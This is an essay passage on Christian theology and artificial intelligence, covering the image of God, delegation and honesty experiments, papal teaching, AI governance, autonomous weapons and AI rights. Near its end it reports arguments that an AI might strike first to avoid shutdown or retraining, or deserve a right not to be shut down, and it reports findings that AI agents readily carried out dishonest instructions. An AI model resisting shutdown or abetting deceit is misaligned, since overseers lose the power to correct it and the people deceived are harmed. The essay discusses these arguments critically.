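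Sin is a person's own act, so a chatbot can't commit it on someone's behalf. But the officials add that freedom needs certain social and cultural conditions, and that psychological and educational influences often obscure it. AI could be one of those influences, and it might make people less guilty as well as less free. The Second Vatican Council taught that a conscience keeps its dignity when it errs through unavoidable ignorance, but not when the person has made little effort to find out what is good. A girl who has taken every moral question to a chatbot since she was four might be unavoidably ignorant. A welfare official who stops reading the files because the scores are usually right is closer to the person who makes little effort.

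The claim that moral capacities could weaken fits with a distinction that two early theologians, Irenaeus and John of Damascus, made between the "image" and the "likeness" of God in Genesis. God gives everyone the image, and people grow into the likeness by using their freedom well, with God's help. That growth can slow or stop while the image remains.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) makes a version of this claim. The commission warns that delegating calculation, reasoning and translation "could diminish the mental agility and creativity of the individual". It is more worried that people will come to accept only what AI can process as knowledge, and treat questions about right and wrong as matters of taste. It also asks whether projects to redesign humanity would transform human beings or distort them "in terms of their essence". But it holds that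 the soul gives each person a human form, and that even someone who dreams of leaving human nature behind "inevitably acts as a human being". This seems to imply that the essence is safe, and that any distortion would have to be in how people live.

### The image of God beside a better machine

A different difficulty is that people might no longer see why they are special if a machine outperformed everyone. Dorobantu, who had played the board game Go for most of his life, felt some of this in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. Go masters calculate, but they also talk about moves that feel good or look beautiful. He thinks their play draws on patience, humility and courage, none of which AlphaGo needed to win.

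The interpretation of God's image as human reason is the most vulnerable to AI. If people resemble God because they reason, a machine that reasons better might seem to resemble God more closely. Defenders of this view can say that the machine only imitates reasoning, but they will have to say so about more and more things. The Vatican's doctrinal officials hold a less vulnerable view. They write that the image "does not define the soul or its intellectual abilities" but means the dignity of man and woman. They still base personhood on a rational nature, by which they mean the kind of being someone is, regardless of how well that person reasons. This protects the doctrine but makes it harder to explain to anyone who wants to see what a rational nature does.

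The functional reading, in which humans represent God by ruling and caring for the earth, faces a more practical threat. Dorobantu points out that humanity's record, which includes factory farming and a warming climate, would not be hard for a superintelligence to beat. He answers this threat by drawing on Dumitru Stăniloae, the Romanian theologian who wanted technology limited to people's real needs. Stăniloae thought humans have a priestly task of raising the material world toward God so that they can meet God through it. Some futurists expect intelligence to fill the universe one day, but Dorobantu thinks spreading information is no substitute for this task, because he sees no point in the process without love between creator and creature.

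This answer gives people a job that no machine could take, but only by defining that job in a way outsiders can't check. It also barely addresses the ordinary half of the task. Suppose a king hands the government to an able regent and spends thirty years hunting. He is still the king, but he has forgotten how to rule and his subjects no longer bring him their disputes. People under a governing superintelligence would keep the image if it is an appointment from God, but they would have given up most of it if it also consists in doing the work.

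AI challenges the relational reading least, because God's relationship with people does not depend on how they compare with machines. Dorobantu also argues that machines are unlikely to have relationships of the human kind. People love one another partly because they are incomplete and mortal, and they risk being hurt. A system with backup copies on several computers takes no such risk. Because God accepted suffering and death in Jesus, Dorobantu thinks people resemble God most when they are loving and vulnerable.

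Dorobantu also expects AI to be too coldly rational to fall in love. That describes AlphaGo better than the chatbots of 2026, which learn from human writing and can talk about love at length. His argument that love requires vulnerability is stronger, because a chatbot that tells a lonely man it loves him has nothing to lose if he leaves. But classical theology holds that God's own nature cannot suffer, and that Father, Son and Spirit loved one another before the world existed. If so, love does not always require vulnerability, and his argument can apply only to love between creatures.

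Ladas bases his case against machine personhood on Orthodox theology, not on what machines feel or risk. In that theology, a person is a unique being with a soul and a body, whom God creates and calls into communion with God and neighbour. Engineers can build something that behaves like a person, but they cannot issue that call. Ladas considers the objection that it would be arbitrary to deny personhood to a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a human. He replies that behaviour was never the basis of personhood, and that such a machine would still lack the "sacramental and ecclesial dimensions" of the Orthodox understanding of a human being.

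Ladas's appeal to sacraments would imply that the billions of people who have never received one are not persons, though he does not doubt that they are. His argument is better when it depends only on God's act of creation, but then, like the Southern Baptist position, it has little to offer someone who does not believe in the creator.

Ladas also worries about what AI does to those who are already persons, warning that it can create an "illusion of relationship without authentic reciprocity". So the relational reading gives Christians the most reason to worry about AI in everyday life, even though it is the reading least threatened by a rival image of God. A widow who talks to a patient chatbot every evening bears God's image as fully as before. But if she stops calling her sister because the chatbot is easier company, she has given up some of what the image is for on this reading.

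### Limits and love in *Magnifica Humanitas*

In paragraphs 112 to 130 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV says the "very essence of our humanity" lies in the capacity for relationship and love. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026), who heads the Vatican's doctrinal department, devoted his presentation of the encyclical to paragraphs 118 to 130. He called them the "most theological" because they concern people's "yes" to God and how this changes their hearts. He added that Leo calls humanity magnificent while admitting how wounded it is and how much evil it can do.

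Leo criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the body, including ageing and death. Posthumanists doubt that there is a distinct human form worth preserving, and welcome mixtures of human and machine. The International Theological Commission, which had defined both movements a few months earlier, called the transhumanist hope of immortality "both naive and arrogant" and posthumanism a form of escapism. It noted that both often start from resentment of human life as it is, and feared that they would divide humanity into an enhanced group and a primitive one that was bound to die out.

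Leo holds, against both movements, that love grows within human limits. For example, a man who gets up at night to help his ill wife becomes more patient over the years. It is hard to see how he would have learned this if neither of them could ever need anything. The commission similarly says that disability can be an occasion for wisdom and beauty, although God does not directly will it.

The argument that limits help love to grow could be used to excuse suffering, or to question why Christians run hospitals. Leo and the commission do not oppose medicine, and the commission welcomes its gains, but they object to treating every limit as a defect. They therefore need a way to tell the limits people should accept from the ones they should remove, and the commission's phrase "what is humanly sensible" does not provide one. Even if love grows among limits, more limits would not necessarily produce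 more love, since hunger and exhaustion can make people selfish. If superintelligence cured dementia, families would still have many other occasions to be patient with one another.

Leo's account of the human essence has a practical advantage, however, because it does not depend on people being cleverer than machines, so new models do not threaten that essence. People can also fail at love even when technology plays no part. A section titled "Two cities and two loves" recalls Augustine, who saw all of history as a conflict between people who love themselves to the point of despising God and people who love God to the point of forgetting themselves. On this view, a safe and obedient superintelligence could still serve self-love rather than love of God.

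Both documents also say that the wish to become more than human is good. The commission borrows a word Dante invented in the *Paradiso*, *trasumanar*, which means to pass beyond the human. God raises Dante beyond the human, and the commission contrasts this with the serpent's promise in Genesis that people can become like gods by taking something for themselves.

### C. S. Lewis on the few who would remake the rest

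The commission complains that nobody has explained who would decide what an improved humanity should be. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis had raised this question in 1943 in *The Abolition of Man*. He took three examples of "man's conquest of nature", the aeroplane, the radio and contraception, and argued that each gives some people power over others, with nature as the instrument. The owner of an aeroplane, for example, can refuse to carry someone or can bomb him.

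Lewis then argued that each generation that shapes its descendants, by education or by breeding, takes away some of their power to shape themselves. If one generation ever learned to make people exactly as it pleased, everyone born later would be its product. Within that generation, a small number of planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would hold the power.

Earlier teachers had also formed the young, but they tried to pass on a morality they believed bound them too. Lewis thought the great civilisations broadly shared this morality, which he called the *Tao*, after the Chinese word for "way". The Conditioners would stand outside it, because they would be choosing everyone else's conscience. Having set aside every standard for choosing, they could only follow their own impulses, which would come from heredity, digestion or the weather. Nature would then rule humanity through the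 impulses of a few people, just when humanity thought it had conquered nature.

Lewis wrote of the people the Conditioners would produce, "They are not men at all: they are artefacts." Taken literally, this means that human beings can lose their humanity, which Catholic doctrine denies. It works better as a claim about upbringing. These people would have consciences, but the Conditioners would have chosen their moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether those beliefs were true.

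Many philosophers would dispute Lewis's claim that people who leave the *Tao* are left to follow impulse, since they believe people can reason about right and wrong without an inherited tradition. His point about power is harder to answer. When a company decides how a chatbot should respond to moral questions, a small group of employees influences what millions of people hear. These employees are not yet Conditioners, because they mostly draw on ordinary morality and users can disagree with the chatbot or close it. Whether they could become Conditioners depends partly on how much AI can change people who don't know it is influencing them.

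### How much can AI change people's minds?

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000, but AI was still reliably more persuasive. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI was also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

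The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, experts could match it after some coaching. That makes the result less sinister, because giving people facts and reasons is a respectful way to change their minds, and Christians have tried to persuade people since the apostles. Someone who gives to a children's charity after hearing a good argument has acted freely. But if the information comes faster than anyone can check it, the listener has to trust the speaker, and a false claim may work as well as a true one.

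Lewis would have been more interested in hidden influence, which these experiments did not test. Researchers could study it by having a chatbot argue against users' views on some economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After a few months, the researchers could compare the change in users' views with the effect of a single conversation in which users were told about the attempt to persuade them.

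If opinions hardly moved, that would be evidence against the fear that chatbots could change what people believe without their noticing. But an economic opinion is easier to change back than a conscience, and a few months of adult life are very different from a childhood. Because moral formation is slow, a study of it would have to run much longer.

### Handing over the dishonest part

Delegation may be the more serious danger, and researchers have tested it more directly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) used a game in which people roll a die, report the number, and earn that number of US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest player can expect about 35 cents, while one who always reports a six gets 60. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this game predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive selling.

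The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some of those who delegated had to write rules stating what the machine should report for each number. Others chose the data it would learn from. A third group only set a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit.

About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules and below 20% of those who only set a goal. Someone writing a rule has to type that a two should become a six, which is plainly a lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can avoid thinking about what the machine will do. In later experiments, Köbis and colleagues found that AI agents were more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A clerk may refuse to falsify the accounts, so an employer who replaces him with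 software removes someone whose conscience might have prevented the fraud.

Participants were assigned at random to delegate or not, so the groups were presumably about equally honest at the start, and ten rolls of a die were too few for anyone's character to decay. The experiment therefore shows that people use their consciences less in certain circumstances, but not that their consciences became weaker. Catholic moral teaching calls a situation in which a person is likely to do wrong, and which he therefore has a duty to avoid, a "near occasion of sin". The results suggest that giving a vague instruction to a profit-seeking machine is one. They also suggest that designing systems to make people state exactly what they want done would help.

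Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) studied groups that had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a likely loss for everyone. Groups cooperated more, and succeeded more often, when artificial agents played on the participants' behalf, though the effect was smaller when people and agents played in the same group. Handing the decisions over in advance seems to have protected people from the temptation to hold back later or to retaliate when others did, and monks and married couples make vows for a similar reason.

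The two experiments involved different temptations. In the die game, delegating let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves, while in the common-fund game it bound them to a plan they had made before anyone annoyed them. Whether delegation damages moral behaviour therefore depends largely on whether it hides people's choices or holds them to choices they have already made.

The common-fund study also cites older work showing that people who delegated to other humans tended to pick the agents who would give away the least. Employers have long been able to avoid acting selfishly themselves by having others do it for them, and AI makes this cheap enough for everybody.

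### Have people always feared this?

A sceptic can say that Christians who worry about AI are repeating the mistake of Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot who in 1492 urged his monks to go on copying books by hand although printing had made it unnecessary. Trithemius argued that copying kept the monks from idleness and fixed the words of Scripture in their minds, but he had this argument printed. Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an earlier objection of this kind, in which an Egyptian king rejects the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise when they are not.

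Dorobantu finds a hopeful precedent in theology's response to Darwin. Darwin seemed to threaten the belief that humans are special, but theologians who took him seriously ended up with better accounts of the image of God. Dorobantu quotes the Victorian theologian Aubrey Moore, who said that Darwinism had come "under the guise of a foe" and done "the work of a friend". AI might help theology in the same way, by showing that resembling God never depended on being the most intelligent. This is a good reason not to fear for the doctrine, but it does not tell us much about AI's effect on moral habits, because Darwin's theory changed what people believed about themselves and did not make decisions for them, as AI might.

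The older critics were also partly right. Few people today can recite a whole book of the Bible, as many monks could. Most of us accept this loss because libraries hold far more than anyone can remember. But nobody can store love or courage in a library. If AI weakened those capacities, constant access to good advice would not replace them, because somebody would still have to act on the advice.

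The International Theological Commission distinguishes AI from older tools by how close it comes to the self. Motorways and fast trains changed where people live and work, whereas "intellectual technologies" affect what and how they think. This difference is real, but writing and printing also affect thought. A clearer difference is that AI can answer a reader's particular question, which a book cannot do, and an AI agent can also act on the answer.

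The nearest precedent may be the Catholic confessor. For centuries Catholics took difficult moral questions to confessors, who consulted manuals of cases compiled by experts. In the 1650s Blaise Pascal accused some of these experts, most of them Jesuits, of being so accommodating that a person could find one to permit almost anything. In 1679 the pope condemned a list of their most permissive opinions. Good confessors strengthened many people's consciences, and asking for advice did not destroy anyone's. But people also learned to look for an adviser who would permit what they wanted, and someone who rephrases a question until a chatbot agrees with him is doing the same thing. Unlike a chatbot, a confessor had to answer to a bishop and consider his own conscience and soul.

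### What long-term evidence would show

The history shows both real losses and false alarms, so it leaves the matter open. To settle it, researchers would have to distinguish a lasting change in people from a change in their circumstances. They could adapt Köbis's game by having people use AI agents for a year in work that offers chances to cheat, and then report their own die rolls with no machine involved. If these people were as honest as those who had never delegated, AI would only have given them an opportunity to cheat. Less honest reports would mean that AI had changed them, and researchers could then check whether the effect wore off after some months without it.

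A study of moral judgment would take longer. If a school system introduced AI tutors gradually, choosing by lot which schools went first, researchers could follow the pupils into adulthood, ask them to work through a dilemma alone and explain their answer, and see whether they noticed when an AI gave confident but cruel advice. To test what Leo and Ladas fear, researchers would also have to measure, for example, how often people visit a sick relative or make up after a quarrel. If heavy users did as well as others on all of this after ten or fifteen years, Christians who predict that moral capacities will wither should concede that they were probably wrong.

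Such studies would have serious limits. AI changes so quickly that by the time the results arrived, they would describe systems nobody used. People who choose to rely on AI may also differ from those who do not, so researchers would have to assign AI use at random. And if almost everyone starts using AI, the only people left to compare them with might be groups like the Old Order Amish, who differ from their neighbours in too many other ways. Researchers would therefore need to begin while many children are still growing up without AI.

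## Who should hold control, and by what means?

Parents and schools can decide how early a child starts using AI, but a few companies decide what that AI is like and how fast it changes. Churches that ask for human control of AI therefore have to say which humans they mean. Engineers might be satisfied with a system that stops whenever an authorised person tells it to, whether that person is a chief executive, a general, a government inspector or the nurse in charge of a ward, but the choice of person matters a great deal to everyone else.

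Christians disagree about who should control AI and how. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez looked to the American president for leadership, while the Rome statement made building superintelligence conditional on the agreement of humanity as a whole. Amish congregations decide for themselves. Peter Thiel, who fears world government more than AI, would rather let development continue. Pope Leo XIV wants companies to answer to the law and international institutions to do what single countries cannot.

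### A slower pace and "disarmed" AI

In paragraphs 106 to 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo presents slower development as a form of responsible care. The pace of development affects who gets a say in it. A parliament may need two years to pass a law, and a company can release several generations of a model in that time, so the law may regulate products that nobody uses any more.

In August 2026 Leo told Catholic legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (Holy See Press Office, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a slower pace, which would hinder some innovation. He could answer that drug regulators make companies wait for trial results, and few people think they oppose medicine. But patients sometimes die waiting for a drug that works, so the case for delay is strongest where nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

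Leo also wants people to "disarm" AI. When he presented the encyclical in May, he said he had chosen this strong word deliberately, according to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*. He means more than removing AI from weapons. The word appears in paragraph 110, long before the encyclical discusses war. He used it again on 30 October in his address to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), just after mentioning people whose names are in a border-control database. His other example in the address is unclear because the Italian text refers to a list of suspects, while the English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* has "target list", which sounds like war rather than policing. In either case, he objects to treating a person as a piece of data. It would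 be much harder for inspectors to check whether a border agency had disarmed its software than to count missiles.

Leo also appeals directly to developers, asking them in the encyclical to work for the common good rather than profit, according to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*. Such appeals can work, because skilled engineers are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025. A week before the encyclical came out, Bishop Antonio Staglianò, who heads the Pontifical Academy of Theology, predicted that technology companies would "manipulate" and "bypass" any mere code of ethics, as reported in USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*. He compared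 such codes to charters of human rights, which are beautiful but often ignored. His complaint would apply equally to a badly enforced law, so it is an argument for enforcement.

### Does technical control come first?

In the same paragraphs, Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people decide which morality AI should follow. Many safety researchers would reply that it is pointless to argue about whose values an AI should serve until somebody can steer it, because otherwise it won't serve anyone's. Stuart Russell told the October meeting at the Vatican that leading developers are trying to create superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone on Earth, according to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*. He wants them to turn to technologies that stay under human control.

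Leo XIV agrees with much of this. In his October address, he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. But he holds that control without shared consent is domination. Suppose a company solved alignment completely and built a superintelligence that did exactly what its board wanted. The board could switch the system off at any time, but everyone else would live under a power they could not correct, stop or redirect, much as if the system had escaped human control.

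The two demands are compatible because they address different dangers. Technical control prevents a system from overriding everybody, and shared consent prevents its owners from doing so. The researchers are right that control comes first, in that consent has no effect without it. But if a few people gained sole control of a superintelligence, they would have little reason to share it afterwards, and nobody could make them. Governments would therefore have to settle who may give the orders before the engineers finished, while they could still enforce their decision.

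A harder conflict is over how many people should have powerful AI. Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that Helen Alford, a Dominican sister who heads the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, warned at the October meeting about the concentration of technological and economic power. One remedy would be to let every country, university and town run its own powerful models. But each copy would give somebody another chance to misuse the system or lose control of it, and inspectors can watch five laboratories more easily than five thousand. It might be better to keep the number of laboratories small and share authority over them among many people, including regulators, courts and elected representatives. That would address part of Alford's concern, but not the concentration of wealth.

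It is also unclear what people would be consenting to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This was a real attempt to give more people a say, but the company chose the method and could ignore the outcome, and the participants could not consent on behalf of anyone else.

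Catholics have a further difficulty, because their church teaches that a majority vote does not make an action right. If most people voted for an AI that helped to kill the disabled, Leo would not accept the result. Consent can give someone the authority to govern, but on his own principles it cannot determine what is good, so he needs both consent and a moral limit on what people may consent to. Secular democracies set a similar limit when their constitutions protect minorities from the majority, although judges and voters often disagree about where it is.

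### Subsidiarity and worldwide rules

Subsidiarity is the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, when Mussolini ruled Italy, writing that it is an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. By this principle, a village school should choose its own AI tutor, and the education ministry should step in only if the school cannot manage.

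However, no village can protect itself from a superintelligence that escapes on another continent, and neither can most countries. For such a danger, the lowest level able to decide well may be the whole world. In *Pacem in Terris*, published in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII concluded that peace and other global problems needed a public authority that could act worldwide. He added that countries must set it up by agreement, not by force, and that it should help governments do their own work rather than replace them.

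So there is no contradiction in principle, but there are practical difficulties. The model that tutors children in the village may also be good at breaking into computers. A worldwide limit on such models' capabilities would affect the school, even though nobody there wanted to attack anything. A distant authority is also harder to correct. Villagers can argue with a mayor or vote her out, but they have hardly any influence over an inspectorate in Geneva. Pope Francis warned in *Laudate Deum* against confusing international cooperation with a world authority concentrated in one person or an elite.

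The handling of smallpox is an example of a narrow worldwide rule. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the remaining stocks of the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the World Health Organization inspects both. This didn't require a world government, and local communities still run their own clinics. But it left the virus with the two most heavily armed countries. A similar rule for superintelligence might reduce the number of places where people could lose control of it, but also give the few who kept it the power that Leo fears.

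In October Leo XIV called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. He said people already know many of the right principles but need effective institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. The Associated Press quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. He did not propose a particular body or say how it would deal with a government that refused to cooperate. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who chairs the Vatican's commission on AI, asked the same meeting the unresolved question "Who should do what?", as Vatican News reports in Spanish.

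### The American bishops' task force

On 16 September 2026, Catholic bishops in the United States announced a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, in response to Leo's call in the encyclical to "build forms of cooperation", according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its chairman is Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley. Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* reports that more than a dozen bishops went to Congress that day to ask for safeguards on AI and laws to protect children online.

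Before that, about 30 bishops had spent two and a half hours with some seven experts from four technology companies, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). The participants agreed not to reveal who had said what. This probably made the experts more honest, but it is an awkward start for bishops who want decisions about AI to be open to the public. Cantú told the journalist Gina Christian, in *'We all have a voice' on AI*, that companies come to the Church partly because it has no financial interest in AI. They may also come because a bishop's approval helps their reputation. Cantú acknowledged that he had learned everything he knew about AI in the previous five months.

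The task force will run for two years, after which the bishops will close it or make it permanent. In *What’s the task for the USCCB’s AI task force?*, The Pillar doubts that it will achieve much in Congress soon, since even the theologian Charlie Camosy, who has helped connect the Church with technology companies, considers federal regulation "almost unimaginable" in the near future. The Pillar suggests that bishops could have a quicker effect on the institutions they govern. This is subsidiarity in practice, since a diocese does not need permission from Congress to require a person to read every application for help from its charities.

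"Human oversight" needs a definition. The bishops wrote to the leaders of Congress in 2025 that they wanted people to oversee decisions about jobs. The Blaze points out that if a manager cannot explain why an AI system rejected a qualified applicant, putting the manager's name on the rejection does not make the process accountable. The bishops could start by requiring their own managers to see the applicant's file and the system's reasons, and by giving them the authority to overrule it. Such rules would protect people from careless delegation, but they would do almost nothing about a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory. Lobbying may be the only useful thing bishops can do about that risk.

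### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Governments already have such weapons, so arguments about who should control them are more concrete than arguments about superintelligence.

*Antiqua et Nova* calls it a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. The Vatican departments note that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and ask people to take the danger seriously. The step is larger than they suggest. A drone army can kill only as many people as its factories, batteries and explosives allow. To threaten humanity, it would probably need something more, such as nuclear weapons or an AI system that could run the factories by itself. But autonomous weapons do remove an old limit on killing, the number of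 people willing to do it.

Leo discusses weapons beyond human governance in the fifth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*. At its presentation, he said "very troubling voices" had told him about weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*. His account is secondhand, so it is better evidence of his concern than of what any weapon can do.

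Avvenire's *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026) bases its religious argument on Genesis, where God holds Cain answerable for his brother and, after the flood, demands an account of each human life from other human beings. It concludes that people may not hand this responsibility to a machine. The article applies the argument beyond war, to AI systems that select embryos or decide which incurable patients receive palliative care.

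By itself, this shows only that someone must answer for every killing. A soldier who buries a landmine doesn't choose its victim, but he can still be responsible for the death. To rule out autonomous weapons, Christians must also hold that it is wrong to kill a person whom nobody has considered as a person. Leo supplies this premise when he says that people on a list risk becoming mere data. Many secular critics of these weapons agree with him.

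The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued on the other side that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines don't panic or take revenge. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, and love of neighbour would be a reason to oppose it. A Christian could still oppose the weapons, as many oppose torture even when it might save lives, but would have to admit that more civilians might die as a result. Arkin was writing about future machines, and so far nobody has shown that such weapons reliably do better than soldiers in the confusion of a real war.

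Leo XIV asks for human control that is effective, informed and responsible. Suppose an officer has twenty seconds to approve each target that an AI system recommends, and sees only a photograph and a score. She can refuse, so her control is effective in a narrow sense. But it is not informed, because she has no time to find out whether the man in the photograph is a fighter, and she cannot be fully responsible for a judgment she had no chance to make. An army could therefore have a human approve every strike and still fail Leo's standard.

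His critique of alignment is especially persuasive here. A perfectly reliable weapon would fire on protesters whenever its commander ordered it to, so better engineering would make it safer for the commander but more dangerous to the protesters. Reliability still matters because an unreliable weapon might mistake an ambulance for a tank, but reliability cannot replace a law that binds the commander.

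In his October address, Leo urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps toward a ban. Governments have discussed such weapons at UN meetings there for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. A group of experts has worked on elements of a possible text, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a binding text might fall well short of the ban Leo wants, and the weapons continue to change during the negotiations.

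If the talks fail, willing countries could make a treaty of their own, as they did on landmines in 1997. The Holy See was among the first to ratify that treaty. It greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. So a partial treaty can save many lives, but it is weakest where governments feel most threatened. It would be much less useful against superintelligence, because a single country outside the treaty could still endanger everyone.

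### Could AI itself have rights?

If the law allowed an AI system to own property, sign contracts or refuse to be shut down, some control would pass to the machine. In October, Leo objected that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility. Letters from Leo illustrates this objection with the case of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after months of conversations with a chatbot. If the law treated a chatbot as a person, its maker could tell a mother like Garcia that the chatbot was to blame.

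When a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about refunds, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. Though much smaller in scale, the case supports Leo's fear that companies would use legal personhood as an excuse, and it shows that existing law can deal with that excuse.

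Legal personhood has never required a soul, a principle the Church helped to establish. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV treated corporate bodies such as cathedral chapters as persons only in law, and reasoned that nobody could excommunicate them because they had no souls. Companies are legal persons today. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", partly so that they could pay for damage they caused. If the law required these robots to carry insurance, victims might get compensation more easily than by proving which programmer was at fault. But legislators could require insurance without granting personhood, and a corporation, unlike a robot, has human directors whom a court can punish.

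Leo's argument about responsibility works less well against rights that only protect. Laws against cruelty protect horses, and a horse's owner still pays if it kicks someone. Similarly, a government could forbid people to torment an AI system without making the system liable for anything. To oppose such a law, Leo has to rely on his claim that AI feels neither joy nor pain.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argue there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future. They do not claim that any system is conscious now. They ask companies to look for evidence and prepare policies, because people have often been too slow to recognise suffering in animals. Such preparation need not be expensive. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently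 abusive conversations, partly in case the models have interests that matter morally.

Christians can also find reasons to leave the question open. Ted Peters has asked whether forcing an AI with a self to stay aligned would be a kind of slavery. Alan Turing, who was not a believer, argued in 1950 that people who say a machine cannot have a soul seem to limit what God can do. He wrote that parents do not create their children's souls, and that engineers might likewise be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Catholics can reply that a soul is the form of a living body, and a computer is not alive. They can also accept that God could give a machine some other kind of inner life, while seeing no sign that he has. Turing's argument is a good reason not to rule out machine souls forever, but it is not evidence that any present system has one.

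In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a case for AI rights that does not depend on consciousness. They argue that if people can switch off or retrain an AI at will, an AI with its own goals has reason to strike first. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it could gain from trade and would have something to lose from a conflict. This could work while people still had something useful to offer AI systems, but once machines did nearly everything better, people might have little left to trade, and AI systems would own a growing share of the world.

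A right not to be shut down would create a more direct problem, because people could not keep control of a system they were forbidden to stop. Yoshua Bengio opposes AI rights for this reason, though he makes no claim about souls. A government unsure whether AI can suffer could forbid pointless cruelty to AI systems and still require that people keep the power to switch them off.
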